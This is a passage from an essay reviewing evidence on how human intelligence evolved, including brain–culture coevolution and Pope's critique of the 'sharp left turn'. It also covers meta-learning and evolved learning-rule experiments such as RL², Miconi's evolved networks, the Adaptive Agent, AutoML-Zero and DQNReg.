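Primates provide some support for it. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) cites a correlation of 0.48 to 0.61 between group size and the relative size of the neocortex, the largest part of the primate brain. But the relationship doesn't hold outside primates, and social skill doesn't always come with other abilities. Hyenas do about as well as the larger monkeys and apes on social problems, but Burkart and colleagues found no evidence that hyenas are unusually good at anything else. Marmosets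 and their relatives do better than capuchin and squirrel monkeys on social problems but worse on physical ones. So competition within a group can produce social specialists instead of general learners.

A model by González-Forero and Gardner, which Muthukrishna and colleagues discuss, also gives rivalry between individuals a small role. The model tracks how an animal divides its energy between brain, body and reproduction. It produced human-like results when about 60 per cent of the challenges were ecological, 30 per cent involved cooperation and 10 per cent came from competition between groups.

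### Learning from others

Burkart and colleagues favour a third explanation, in which learning from others makes the benefits of a large brain outweigh its drawbacks. A young animal that follows its mother doesn't have to discover for itself which foods are safe or which objects deserve attention. For example, chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities don't. When animals can learn from others, extra brain tissue leads more reliably to useful skills, so evolution is more likely to favour it.

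This process can reinforce itself. Better learners retain more of what earlier generations discovered, which leaves more for the next generation to learn and makes good learners even more successful. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* explains that relying heavily on social learning should also favour longer childhoods and more parental care. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* points out that the skills being learned could be of almost any kind, provided they are mentally demanding, need accurate copying and help with reproduction. Outwitting rivals could be one of these skills, so evidence for social competition doesn't necessarily count against the cultural explanation.

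The psychologist Andrew Whiten, who helped to develop the cultural explanation, objects in his commentary on the review that copying is useful largely because it saves animals from working things out. Wild chimpanzees crack nuts only in the far west of Africa, which suggests that most chimpanzees couldn't invent the technique. But experiments show that they can learn it by watching, so once one animal has invented it, the others don't need to be clever enough to do the same. Human children even copy steps that visibly do nothing. Burkart and colleagues argue that learning from others still involves individual practice, so selection for one also favours the other. Whiten replies that practising a technique is very different from reasoning.

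The same difficulty applies to selection for sample efficiency. Opening a lock with 1,000 possible combinations takes about 500 attempts by trial and error, but only one after watching somebody else open it. Breeding animals to open locks in few attempts might produce excellent copiers that are helpless with a lock nobody has opened before.

### A simulation of brains and culture

Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated how brain size and culture could evolve together. The simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 individuals who know nothing. Each individual has a brain of size $b$ and acquires an amount of useful knowledge $a$, which can't exceed $b$. An individual that learns alone typically acquires a fixed fraction of what its brain can hold, while one that copies an older individual typically acquires a fixed fraction of what that individual knows. Brain size evolves, along with the tendency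 to copy others and the ability to choose knowledgeable individuals to copy.

An individual's chance of dying before it can reproduce is

$$d = \frac{b^2}{10{,}000}\,e^{-\lambda a/b}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much knowledge helps with survival. If $\lambda$ is 2, an individual with a brain of size 50 has a 25 per cent chance of dying when its brain is empty, about 9 per cent when half full and about 3 per cent when full. A large full brain still carries a higher risk of death than a small full one, so survival alone never favours larger brains. But groups with more knowledge can support more members, and in most versions of the simulation knowledgeable individuals also have more offspring.

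The simulation ran for 200,000 generations, or about 5 to 6 million years of human evolution, under many combinations of settings. In most cases individuals still learned mainly by themselves at the end. In a small range of cases, culture accumulated until the average individual knew more than it could plausibly have learned alone. Muthukrishna and colleagues set the threshold at a chance of less than 0.1 per cent that an individual with an average brain would reach that level unaided. Four conditions made this outcome more likely:

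- **Accurate copying.** If each generation passes on 85 per cent of what it knows and adds nothing new, only about 20 per cent is left after ten generations. With 99 per cent accuracy, 90 per cent is left. When the simulation began with individuals who learned alone, copying had to be almost perfect for culture to accumulate.
- **Fairly good individual learners.** If individuals learn too well alone, they have little reason to copy. If they learn too badly, nobody has much worth copying.
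- **Limited inequality in reproduction.** When the most knowledgeable individuals have nearly all the offspring, brains grow quickly at first, but the population loses the variation it needs to develop social learning. Such populations often die out.
- **Surroundings where knowledge pays.** Knowledge has to improve survival enough to offset much of the cost of a large brain.

The third condition shows a risk in designing an outer loop. Early in the simulation, individuals who learn alone know the most because there is hardly any knowledge to copy. Strong selection for individual knowledge therefore favours lone learners and can prevent culture from developing, even though culture would eventually give everyone more knowledge.

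The researchers fix the efficiency of individual learning at the start of each run of this simulation, so it can't evolve. Brains still grow, and knowledge still accumulates. The simulation therefore shows how human-like brain growth could happen without individuals becoming more efficient at learning from their own experience. Muthukrishna and colleagues suspect that both individual learning and copying would improve if they could evolve.

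The simulation matches real animals better on some measures than on others. Among simulated species that relied mainly on social learning, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72, somewhat higher than in real primates. The correlation between brain size and the length of the learning period was only 0.17, compared with 0.61 between brain size and the juvenile period in primates, although the two periods aren't exactly the same. If social competition drove the growth of brains, we would also expect larger brains in larger groups, so the correlation with group size isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

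Muthukrishna and colleagues also suggest how the effects of climate and culture could have combined. Africa's forests may have supported large-brained ancestors who learned mostly by themselves. As the forests gave way to savannah, food became harder to find and large brains harder to support, so copying may have become the more efficient way to acquire knowledge. They call this speculative and haven't tested it in the simulation.

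### When learning quickly pays

An animal has to put time and energy into learning before it benefits, so a longer life gives it more time to use what it learns. If a skill takes five years to learn, an animal that lives for six years can use it for one year, while an animal that lives for 40 can use it for 35. Large brains also take longer to grow. Burkart and colleagues therefore argue that large brains can evolve only in species that can increase adult survival, which is difficult where predators kill many adults regardless of what those adults do.

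Parental care helps make this slow start possible. Parents and other helpers feed the young while their brains grow, and protect them from mistakes that would otherwise be fatal. Having more adults around also gives the young more people to learn from.

These conditions favour good learners, but they can make learning speed less important. If the six-year animal learned the skill in half the time, it would have three and a half years to use it instead of one. The 40-year animal would have 37.5 years instead of 35, a gain of 7 per cent. A protected childhood makes speed matter even less, much like the scoring rule that leaves out a learner's first attempts. Human children take many years to become self-supporting, so natural selection may have favoured how much people could eventually learn more than how soon they became competent.

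Culture can make learning speed important again by increasing the amount there is to learn. If a group has 30 years' worth of useful knowledge and childhood lasts 15 years, an ordinary child learns half of it, while a child who learns twice as fast can learn it all. Selection for sample efficiency would then be partly a result of culture, and would favour learning from other people in particular.

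Octopuses show that some flexible intelligence can evolve without long lives or culture. Most live alone, have short lives and face many predators, but they have some of the largest brains of any invertebrate. They use tools, play and can recognise individual people, although their intelligence is nowhere near the human level.

### Pope's argument

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the human leap in abilities came from culture and not from a sudden improvement in the brain. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in ability that some people expect from AI, partly because they think something similar happened in human evolution.

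In most species, Pope says, nearly everything an animal has learned disappears when it dies. Human culture preserves some of what people learn. Pope estimates that a brain makes at least two small changes a second as it learns, or more than a billion in a 20-year generation, while genetic evolution makes only one per generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, by his calculation culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Brains could therefore have improved smoothly for a long time without much visible effect, until culture allowed their learning to accumulate.

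The exact ratio means little, because one change in a brain isn't equivalent to one generation of selection. Much of what a brain learns is soon useless, such as where somebody left a cup, while selection acts on many genes and individuals at once. But the general point is convincing because useful knowledge, unlike genes, can spread through a population within a single lifetime.

A comparison of children and chimpanzees also fits his argument. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes a study in which Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to children aged two and a half and to chimpanzees averaging 10 years old. The two groups did about equally well on physical problems, but the children did far better on social ones, as one would expect if humans specialise in learning from others. However, the children had lived only a quarter as long, so equal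 scores don't show that the two species learn equally fast. Chimpanzees also mature sooner, which makes the comparison hard to interpret either way.

In a commentary on Burkart and colleagues' review, Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues found that the children's lead was larger on tasks more closely linked to the general factor. That would suggest the difference extends beyond social skill. But the correlation was close to perfect only when they kept three tasks, which is too few to establish much.

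The strongest replies to Pope concern what made human culture accumulate. Other animals also pass on some of what they learn. Young animals copy their parents, and chimpanzee communities have their own traditions. If the loss of learning at death had been the only obstacle, one might expect several species to have accumulated culture as humans did. One possible answer is that culture gives other animals a fixed head start in each generation, whereas human culture keeps growing. This describes the difference well but doesn't explain how the growth began.

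Accumulation probably also required better brains. A meerkat that inherited everything its ancestors had learned would still live much like a meerkat, because its ability to understand and invent is limited. The simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues supports this objection, since culture grew rapidly only when individuals could already learn fairly well alone. The order of events suggests the same. Our ancestors had been making stone tools for more than two million years, and their brains had grown to about their present size, before anyone farmed, about 12,000 years ago. Pope accepts that brains improved gradually, so this doesn't refute him, but it makes the effect of culture difficult to separate from that of the brains that made culture possible.

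Culture may also have done more than preserve information. Language lets people combine ideas and solve problems together, and ideas vary, compete and spread in their own evolutionary process. If one of these changes started the leap, the important step was a new way of learning or searching, not just less forgetting between generations. Nobody knows enough about early human culture to rule this out.

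### What one case can show

If culture produced much of human intelligence, selection for individual sample efficiency was at most part of the cause. Nobody could rediscover mathematics, medicine and farming in one lifetime, however quickly they learned. Much of a modern person's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems comes from methods that other people worked out. An outer loop that scores each learner alone and discards everything it learned would leave out this cultural inheritance. Letting learners teach one another would be closer to how humans developed, but the search would no longer select only for individual sample efficiency.

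The causes are also hard to separate because our ancestors' brains grew, their childhoods lengthened and their tools became more elaborate over the same few million years. With only one such lineage, nobody can check what would have happened if brains had grown without culture, or if culture had developed among animals that learned more slowly.

The single case of human intelligence also doesn't show how likely that outcome was. The evidence would be the same whether nearly every lineage under these conditions eventually reached human-level intelligence or only one in a billion did, since only a species that had succeeded could ask the question. Other lineages with large brains and social learning, including apes and whales, haven't developed anything comparable, which suggests that this combination usually isn't enough. The simulation doesn't provide the probability either, because the share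 of runs in which culture took off depends on the settings its designers chose.

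## What do evolved and meta-trained networks learn to do?

Researchers can't rerun human evolution without culture, but they can rerun an outer loop on artificial neural networks as often as their computers allow. They can also withhold some tasks from training and test the finished learner on them. Such experiments have produced networks that learn new tasks within minutes or from fewer than a hundred examples. How much generality they demonstrate depends on how different the withheld tasks were from the training tasks, which varies a good deal.

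### How a network becomes a fast learner

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. To turn a network into a fast learner, researchers repeat the following steps:

1. They draw a task at random from the task distribution.
2. They run the network on the task for a whole lifetime, beginning with its starting weights.
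3. They add up the reward it collects.
4. They do the same with other tasks, each time erasing what the network has learned.
5. The outer loop changes the starting weights, or how easily each connection can change, so that the average total rises.

Suppose each task has two slot machines, one of which pays a coin on every pull while the other never pays. Which machine pays varies at random from one lifetime to the next. Over 100 pulls, a network that always chooses the left machine collects 50 coins on average. A network that starts on the left and switches if the first pull pays nothing collects 99.5 on average. No fixed choice does well on every task, so the outer loop favours networks that experiment, even though nobody programmed that behaviour.

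A network can store what it learns in its weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, as it does in ordinary training. It can also keep its weights fixed during its lifetime and store what it learns in its activity, the signals passing between the units, much as a person can keep a phone number in mind by repeating it. The fixed weights then act as the learning rule, because they determine how each new experience changes the activity. Language models also learn through activity during in-context learning, when they pick up a task from examples in a prompt.

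### Learning stored in activity

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used a slow learning method to produce a fast one. The slow method, reinforcement learning, adjusted a network's weights by gradient descent to increase its reward. At every step, the network received its latest observation, its previous action, the reward for that action, and a signal showing whether an attempt had just ended. The researchers kept the network's activity between attempts at the same task and cleared it only when a new task began. They scored the network on its total reward over all the attempts, so learning sooner raised its score.

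The trained networks did well on slot machines with unknown payout rates. With five machines and ten pulls, a network won 6.7 times on average, as often as the best method designed by people, while random choice won 5 times. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it won 439 times, but the best designed method won 464. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate that method, and it did as well as the method itself. The network could therefore carry out a better strategy than the one the outer loop had found.

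Lifetime length also affected how the networks compared with designed methods. In one set of random decision problems, a learner had 140 unknown quantities to estimate. In lifetimes of 100 steps, which are too short to estimate them all, the network scored 156 and the best of the designed methods scored 150. In lifetimes of 1,000 steps, the network scored 1,914 and the best of the designed methods scored 1,974. Duan and colleagues think the network did better in short lifetimes because it stopped exploring sooner.

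In another experiment, a network had to find a target in a maze that it saw from a first-person view. It trained on 1,000 small mazes, with two attempts at each. In new mazes of the same size, its successful routes averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second, so it was using what it learned on the first. It did not improve further when given more than two attempts, which it had never had in training. In larger mazes, it still found the target about 97 per cent of the time, but it learned less reliably from its first attempt. Its second route was at least as short as its first in 71 per cent of cases, compared with 92 per cent in the small mazes.

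### Evolving a starting point

In *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018) used evolution in the outer loop and gradient descent only for learning within a lifetime. Each genome contained a network's starting weights and, in the harder experiments, settings such as its learning rate. In the Baldwin version, offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned.

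In the simplest experiment, the network faced a wave with a different height and position in each lifetime. It saw ten points on the wave, corrected its weights five times and then predicted ten other points. A smaller final error gave it higher fitness. A network that could not learn could at best output the average of all the waves.

The evolved networks did about as well as those from MAML, a widely used method that finds good starting weights by gradient descent. MAML needed less data in the outer loop on simple problems like this one, but evolution can also adjust settings whose gradients can't be calculated. The evolved network produced a wave before seeing any points, so learning only had to adjust it. It had evolved to encode what all the tasks had in common, as the Bayesian theory predicts. Starting with a wave would probably be of little use if the next task were to fit a straight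 line.

The harder experiments used a simulated cheetah that had to run at a target speed or in a target direction and could work out the target only from its rewards. Fitness was the total reward over ten episodes of 30 simulated seconds, which favored fast learners. Fernando and colleagues compared the Baldwin version with one in which cheetahs kept what they learned from one episode to the next and passed it on to their offspring. In a third version, the cheetahs did not learn.

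When the required direction alternated, the Baldwin version did best. The cheetahs that inherited learned weights did worst because they became stuck running backwards. When the target was a speed, inheriting learned weights worked best, because the target rose in small steps and the last solution was always a good place to start. The ranking for direction is tentative because it is based on only five runs in total.

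In the Baldwin version of the direction experiment, selection for speed strengthened learning instead of replacing it with instinct, because no inborn behaviour could suit both directions. Learning rates evolved to between 0.005 and 0.01 in that version, but fell to about 0.00001 in the version with inherited learning. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, inborn answers replaced learning because the right answer never changed.

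### Evolving where learning happens

Fernando and colleagues tested their networks on the same range of tasks the networks had evolved on. In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, Miconi (2021) withheld a type of task from evolution.

Miconi's networks had 70 units and learned simple rules. In each trial, a network received two signals in sequence, each 0 or 1, answered 0 or 1, and then received feedback on whether the answer was correct. There are 16 possible rules for turning two signals into an answer, such as "answer 1 only if both signals are 1". The rule stayed the same for a lifetime of 400 trials, during which the network had to learn it.

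The strength of each connection is

$$w = W + \Pi P$$

The network inherits each connection's starting weight, $W$, and its plasticity, $\Pi$, which is how much experience can change the connection. $P$ starts at zero in every lifetime and changes with experience. During a trial, small random disturbances alter the activity of some units. If the answer has a large error, the learning rule changes $P$ to discourage the disturbances that preceded it, while a small error leaves $P$ almost unchanged. Miconi fixed this rule in advance, so evolution could only determine where it acted and how strongly.

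These networks store the first signal in their activity until the second arrives, and they store the rule in their weights from one trial to the next.

The evolutionary search ran for 1,000 generations. In each generation, it tested 1,000 mutated copies of a network and combined their mutations, giving more weight to those that reduced error. This is more like gradient descent than like breeding from the few best copies, but it needs only the copies' scores.

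Miconi evolved networks on 14 rules, withholding the rule "are the two signals the same?" and its opposite. Random networks with uniform plasticity barely learned the withheld rule, but evolved networks learned it within a lifetime. When Miconi repeated the experiment without plasticity, the networks failed even on the rules used in evolution.

The withheld rule was a demanding test because it differed in kind from all the training rules, although the signals and possible answers were the same. For each of the other 14 rules, a network can find the answer by weighting each signal, adding the results and comparing the total with a threshold. No set of weights works for "same or different", because what one signal implies depends on the other.

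However, the evolved networks were not very sample-efficient. A perfect learner would need to see each of the four signal combinations once, which takes about eight trials on average if they are equally common. The evolved networks took many more. Miconi scored only the last 100 trials of each lifetime, so a network that learned the rule in 10 trials scored almost no higher than one that took 300.

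### When learning improves but performance does not

Selection for learning usually also improves performance. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Benjamin Midler and Alejandro Pan Vazquez describe an exception. They evolved networks to balance a pole on a moving cart. Each network practised for 100 episodes before the researchers scored it, and its offspring inherited the weights it had before practising.

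After 2,000 generations, the evolved network kept the pole up for about 5 steps on average. An untrained network kept it up for about 7, and networks trained by either evolution or gradient descent alone reached the maximum of 1,000. But when the networks were given the same situations, the evolved network's left-or-right choices matched those of the successful networks more often than chance would predict.

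Their other task was to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. On this task, evolved networks needed only about a tenth as many rounds of training as unevolved ones. Yet their error had stayed flat or risen over the 4,000 generations before that training. Midler and Pan Vazquez interpret this as learning ability that had built up without visibly affecting performance.

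The journal eLife published the paper in August 2026 with an assessment that called the investigation useful but its evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that go through repeated rounds of brief training and random noise without selection, to find out how much selection contributed.

The paper's settings suggest that such a control matters. Every generation added random changes to the weights, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, those changes would add up to a standard deviation of about 0.6 even without selection, whereas all the original weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1. Networks with larger starting weights often get through the slow early phase of training sooner, so random drift alone might explain part of the improvement.

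The other reviewer suspected that evolution had merely made the network respond differently to every item, which would turn a structured problem into an easier one. The reviewer also pointed out that the method closely resembles earlier work, including that of Fernando and colleagues, and that the results may depend heavily on how long each generation practises. The researchers also tested each network on the task it had evolved for, so the experiment can't show whether evolution improved learning in general.

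### From memorising to learning

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) varied the number of training tasks to find out when a network stops memorising and starts learning. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they mixed the pixels of every picture according to a random formula and shuffled the ten labels. In one task, pictures of a 3 might all look like similar noise and be labelled 7.

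A Transformer saw a series of labeled pictures and had to predict the label of the next one. Its weights stayed fixed during the series, so it could learn only through its activations. The outer loop used gradient descent to minimize the sum of the errors after zero examples, one example, two examples and so on. Minimizing this sum directly rewarded sample efficiency, much like using the area under a learning curve as the score.

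As the number of tasks grew, the networks went through three stages:

- **Memorising.** With few tasks, the network gave correct answers on familiar tasks from the first picture and did not improve with more examples.
- **Identifying.** With more tasks, it improved as it saw examples, but only on tasks it had trained on. It was working out which familiar task it faced.
- **Learning.** With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it also improved on new tasks.

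The score alone doesn't explain the last stage, because the best possible learner on 8,192 tasks would still identify its task and use a stored solution. The network's limited size probably acted like a tight genomic bottleneck, since a general method takes less space to store than thousands of separate solutions.

The general method also worked on other image collections. After training on digits and seeing 99 examples, the network classified 62 per cent of pictures of clothes and 53 per cent of Japanese characters correctly. A standard network trained by gradient descent on the same number of examples got 51 and 38 per cent. On colour photographs, the meta-trained network got only 19 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

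The pictures of clothes and characters still have the same format as the digits, with each picture belonging to one of ten classes. A rule as simple as "use the label of the most similar earlier picture" would also work across collections, because random mixing largely preserves which pictures are similar. The results show that the network learned a reusable method, but that method may be fairly simple.

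Its generality also had a drawback, because the random mixing destroyed the arrangement of the pixels and the network could not learn that edges and shapes matter. When Kirsch and colleagues first passed the pictures through another network trained on ordinary photographs, accuracy on the colour photographs rose to about 45 per cent with 100 examples, more than double what the general method had achieved. The system could still learn from other kinds of picture.

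The size of a network's memory during a lifetime predicted its learning ability better than the number of weights it had. A Transformer can refer back to every earlier example, while an older type of recurrent network must compress everything it has seen into a fixed-size internal state. In the main comparison, the recurrent network scored 25 per cent on new digit tasks and the Transformer scored 74 per cent.

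The outer loop sometimes made almost no progress for about 35,000 steps before the network suddenly began to learn. Such a plateau could seriously hinder an evolutionary search, since selection has little to act on if all candidates score about the same. Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau by using the same label order in part of the training, which gave the network something easy to memorise first. Even when this easy part was large, the network went on to learn the general method.

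### The Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach of RL² on a much larger scale. Its Adaptive Agent, built at DeepMind, acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. The agent has a first-person view and receives a goal, such as bringing two objects together. Each task also has rules about how objects change. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close, a purple cube might replace them. Some of the rules can be hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment.

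In training, the agent had one to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after every attempt, but the agent kept its memory. Gradient descent in the outer loop adjusted the weights to increase the reward, which the agent could earn in any attempt. In tests the weights stayed fixed, so any improvement came from activity in the agent's network.

The researchers tested the agent on 1,000 tasks drawn from the training distribution but not used in training. On over 80 per cent of them, it did better with more attempts. They also designed 30 tasks by hand and gave them to the agent and to trained human players. The agent improved about as fast as the people, and often faster in the first few attempts. The people reported lag in the game, which may have lowered their scores.

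In one of these tasks, combining the wrong objects makes them disappear, and the player can no longer succeed in that attempt. The agent tried different combinations in its first attempts. Once it found the right combination, it repeated that combination by shorter routes. With eight attempts, the agent did nearly as well as a version that had received extra training on the hand-made tasks.

People could solve a few tasks that the agent couldn't. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which hardly ever happens in XLand. This fits the theory that a learner is fast at whatever was common in training. A toddler might manage this task, but the agent couldn't after training for 100 billion steps, more than a century of continuous play.

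Bauer and colleagues also tested which parts of the training mattered. Agents with an ordinary recurrent memory did not adapt in this world, while those that could look back over earlier moments did. Training on randomly chosen tasks worked much worse than training on tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that stage. An agent with 25 billion training tasks did better on new ones than an agent with 200 million, and the gain was greater for a larger network. Kirsch and colleagues needed only 8,192 tasks to get a general method for pictures, so the number required depends on what the tasks have in common.

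The agent could also learn from demonstrations, although it had never trained with them. When a more experienced agent controlled its body during the first attempt, the agent did better in later attempts, but not as well as the demonstrator. This is some evidence that its way of learning extends beyond the situations it trained in. In early tests, human demonstrations helped a lot on some tasks, but couldn't make up for skills the agent hadn't learned while training in XLand.

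### How far the tests went

The six systems differ in their outer loop, in what they rewarded and in how far their tests went beyond training:

| System | Outer loop | Reward for sample efficiency | Most distant test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Gradient descent | Direct: total reward over the lifetime | Larger mazes |
| Fernando and colleagues | Evolution | Indirect: error after five corrections, or total reward | New targets from the same range |
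| Miconi | Evolution | Weak: error late in the lifetime | A new kind of rule for the same signals |
| Midler and Pan Vazquez | Evolution | Indirect: score after limited practice | The same task |
| Kirsch and colleagues | Gradient descent | Direct: error after every number of examples | Other collections of pictures |
| Bauer and colleagues | Gradient descent | Direct: reward in every attempt | Hand-made tasks in the same world |

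In the six experiments, gradient descent produced the fast learners that handled the widest range of tasks. This is good evidence that rewarding sample efficiency over many tasks can produce learners that cope with new ones, but only indirect evidence that evolution would find such learners. Miconi's experiment is the best evidence that an evolved learner can handle a new kind of task, but its score barely rewarded fast learning. None of the six experiments combined evolution, a direct reward for sample efficiency and a test on an unfamiliar kind of task.

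Even the more distant tests kept the same inputs and outputs. Hoppmann and Scholz, who trace meta-learning from MAML and RL² to the Adaptive Agent, note that researchers generally assume that all tasks in a distribution share the same kind of observations and the same lifetime length. This assumption lets one network run on all the tasks, but it excludes many that a general intelligence should be able to learn. A person who has learned card games can then learn cooking or a foreign language, while the Adaptive Agent can attempt only tasks that its body and world allow.

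Hoppmann and Scholz also warn that large AI models increasingly show abilities that researchers used to produce with special meta-training. Without precise measures, it is hard to tell whether these models have learned how to learn. A model that improves after seeing examples may be learning something new or only identifying a task from its training, as the networks did in the second stage of Kirsch and colleagues' experiment. Telling the two apart requires testing the model on tasks known to be new.

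### Does learning over long lifetimes need evolution?

Gradient descent can produce fast learners, but Yom (2026), in *Greedy dynamical meta-learning*, argues that it fails when lifetimes are long. A gradient measures how a tiny change in the weights would affect the result. Over a long lifetime, the effects of that change can grow exponentially, as they do in weather forecasting, until the gradient is useless. Evolution avoids this problem because it only compares the results of whole lifetimes.

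Yom demonstrates the difference with a point that moves as if on taffy being repeatedly stretched and folded. The correct adjustment to the motion is known exactly. An estimate made by comparing whole runs gradually approached it, while one made by following the gradient through every step grew without limit.

Results from the Adaptive Agent suggest the limit is less strict than Yom believes. The original version stopped improving after about 13 attempts. When Bauer and colleagues trained it with up to 24 attempts per task and gave it a longer memory, it could keep adapting for more than half an hour, or over 10,000 steps. Yom points out that researchers usually follow gradients through recurrent networks for fewer than 100 steps. But the Adaptive Agent uses a Transformer, which can refer directly to a much earlier moment, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through every intervening step.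 Half an hour is still very short compared with the years a child spends learning.

Yom also describes a difficulty with evolution. In a network with many weights, most random changes make things worse, and noise makes the effect of any one change hard to detect. Yom estimates that the number of test runs needed to find the right direction grows with the square of the number of weights, so ten times as many weights require a hundred times as many runs. Miconi's network had 4,900 connections, while the larger versions of the Adaptive Agent had hundreds of millions of weights. Yom proposes that networks should learn to generate their own mutations, so that evolution has to adjust only a few numbers.

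## Can automated search find better learning algorithms?

The Adaptive Agent's way of learning is tied to one body and one simulated world, so it wouldn't work on a robot arm with different sensors. A learning rule that changes a network's weights is easier to transfer, because the same rule can train a game player and a robot. If an outer loop found a rule that needed less data than human-designed rules, every agent trained with it would benefit. A rule can also be much smaller than the networks it trains, which avoids some of the difficulty of evolving many weights at once.

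DQN, a method that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2013 to play Atari video games, is a good example of a rule designed by people. It trains a network to estimate how much reward will follow each possible action. After each action, it adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the estimate was:

$$L = \delta^2, \qquad \delta = Q(s_t, a_t) - \left(r_t + \gamma \max_a Q'(s_{t+1}, a)\right)$$

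$Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the total future reward the agent expects from action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The reward it then receives is $r_t$, and $Q'$ is a slightly older copy of the network, which estimates the reward still to come. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the agent expects 10 points. If it receives 2 and then expects 6 more, its first estimate was 2 too high, so the loss is $2^2 = 4$ and the rule lowers the estimate. This method is called temporal-difference learning.

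Researchers have searched for such rules in three forms: as programs or graphs made of simple operations, as neural networks, and as code written by language models.

### Starting from empty programs

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tested how much of machine learning an evolutionary search could find from almost nothing. Each program had one part to set up the memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers, and all three started empty. Mutations added or removed an instruction, changed what an instruction acted on, or replaced a whole part at random. The 65 available operations are typically learned by the end of high school and did not include derivatives or anything specific to machine learning.

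Good programs are extremely rare among all possible programs. Even for a simple linear relationship, random search found only one acceptable program in 10 million, although the researchers had limited the search to the necessary operations and the right number of instructions. Evolution succeeded five times as often, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder.

The number of tasks determined whether evolution produced programs that learn. In one experiment, the programs had to reproduce the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. When there was only one such network, the evolved program had that network's weights written into it. With 100 networks, each with different weights, fixed weights no longer worked, and evolution produced backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight in a network should change. This was made much easier by restricting the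 search to operations that such a network needs. Kirsch and colleagues later found a similar shift from memorising to learning in Transformers.

The researchers then allowed many more operations and tested the programs on telling apart two kinds of small photograph. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program did better than a simple neural network trained by gradient descent. The best program classified 84.1 per cent of the original photographs correctly, compared with 82.2 per cent for the network, and it also beat the network on three other collections of images. The best program added noise to its inputs and combined the weights from different stages of training, much as human-designed methods do.

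Real and colleagues scored programs by their accuracy after training, so limiting the training data made the score a test of sample efficiency. They started evolution from a working network and trained each candidate on only 80 examples, repeated 100 times. In 8 of 30 runs, evolution added random noise inside the network, which makes it harder to memorise the examples. This never happened in 30 runs with 800 examples. Limiting training time instead of data produced a different learning rule. When candidates made only ten passes through 800 examples, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrank during training, compared with only 3 of 30 runs with 100 passes.

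Some evolved programs relied on coincidences. For example, a program might calculate its learning rate from two unrelated numbers that happened to give a good value on the training tasks. The researchers had to find such lines by hand and replace them with settings they could tune for each new task. The design of the search also limited what evolution could find. Programs handled one example at a time, so evolution could not find techniques that compare examples in a batch. Programs also had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately.

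### Evolving a loss function

In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues searched for a better loss than DQN's. Each candidate was a graph of up to 20 operations, such as adding two values or taking the largest value in a list. The operations could include whole neural networks, which meant these didn't have to evolve. The graphs worked with inputs of any size, so the same loss could train agents for different environments.

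To reward sample efficiency directly, Co-Reyes and colleagues scored each candidate in this search by an agent's average reward over its whole training, rather than by the agent's final score. This average is much the same as the area under the agent's learning curve.

Starting from random graphs, evolution rediscovered DQN's loss when the agents had to learn both to balance a pole and to land a spacecraft. It found almost the same formula, but without the discount, when they only had to balance the pole. Each formula reached the maximum score on its own training tasks, so the discount became useful only when the tasks were more varied.

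Searches that started from DQN's loss instead of random graphs reached a training score 40 per cent higher. One of them, which used three simple grid worlds, produced a loss that the researchers call DQNReg:

$$L = \delta^2 + 0.1\,Q(s_t, a_t)$$

The extra term penalises high estimates, which helps because DQN tends to overestimate. If three actions are each worth 5 points but the network's estimates are 4, 5 and 6, DQN uses the highest, 6. With DQNReg, the loss is smallest when an estimate is 0.05 below its target. Since each estimate is part of the target for the one before it, these reductions add up, and with a discount of 0.99 they can reach 5 points in a very long task. The researchers found that DQNReg's estimates stayed well below the true values. This may do little harm, because the agent only needs the best action to have the highest estimate.

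DQNReg matched or beat DQN on almost all the tasks in the comparison, and it needed less data on several that weren't used to evolve it. It also scored higher than DQN on four Atari games, although it had evolved without images. In Road Runner, it scored 65,516 and DQN scored 39,544. Four games are a small sample, and the scores for the older methods came from earlier papers.

This is good evidence that selection for sample efficiency can produce a rule that learns faster on new tasks. But the discovery was modest. After testing about 20,000 programs, the evolutionary search had added one term to a formula people had designed, and researchers were already exploring similar changes by hand.

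### Neural networks as learning rules

A learning rule can also be a neural network that takes in an agent's experience and outputs changes to the agent. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) trained such a network by gradient descent. The network determined both what an agent predicted and how it learned from its predictions. Although the rule was trained only on toy environments, agents using it learned to play Atari games with some success.

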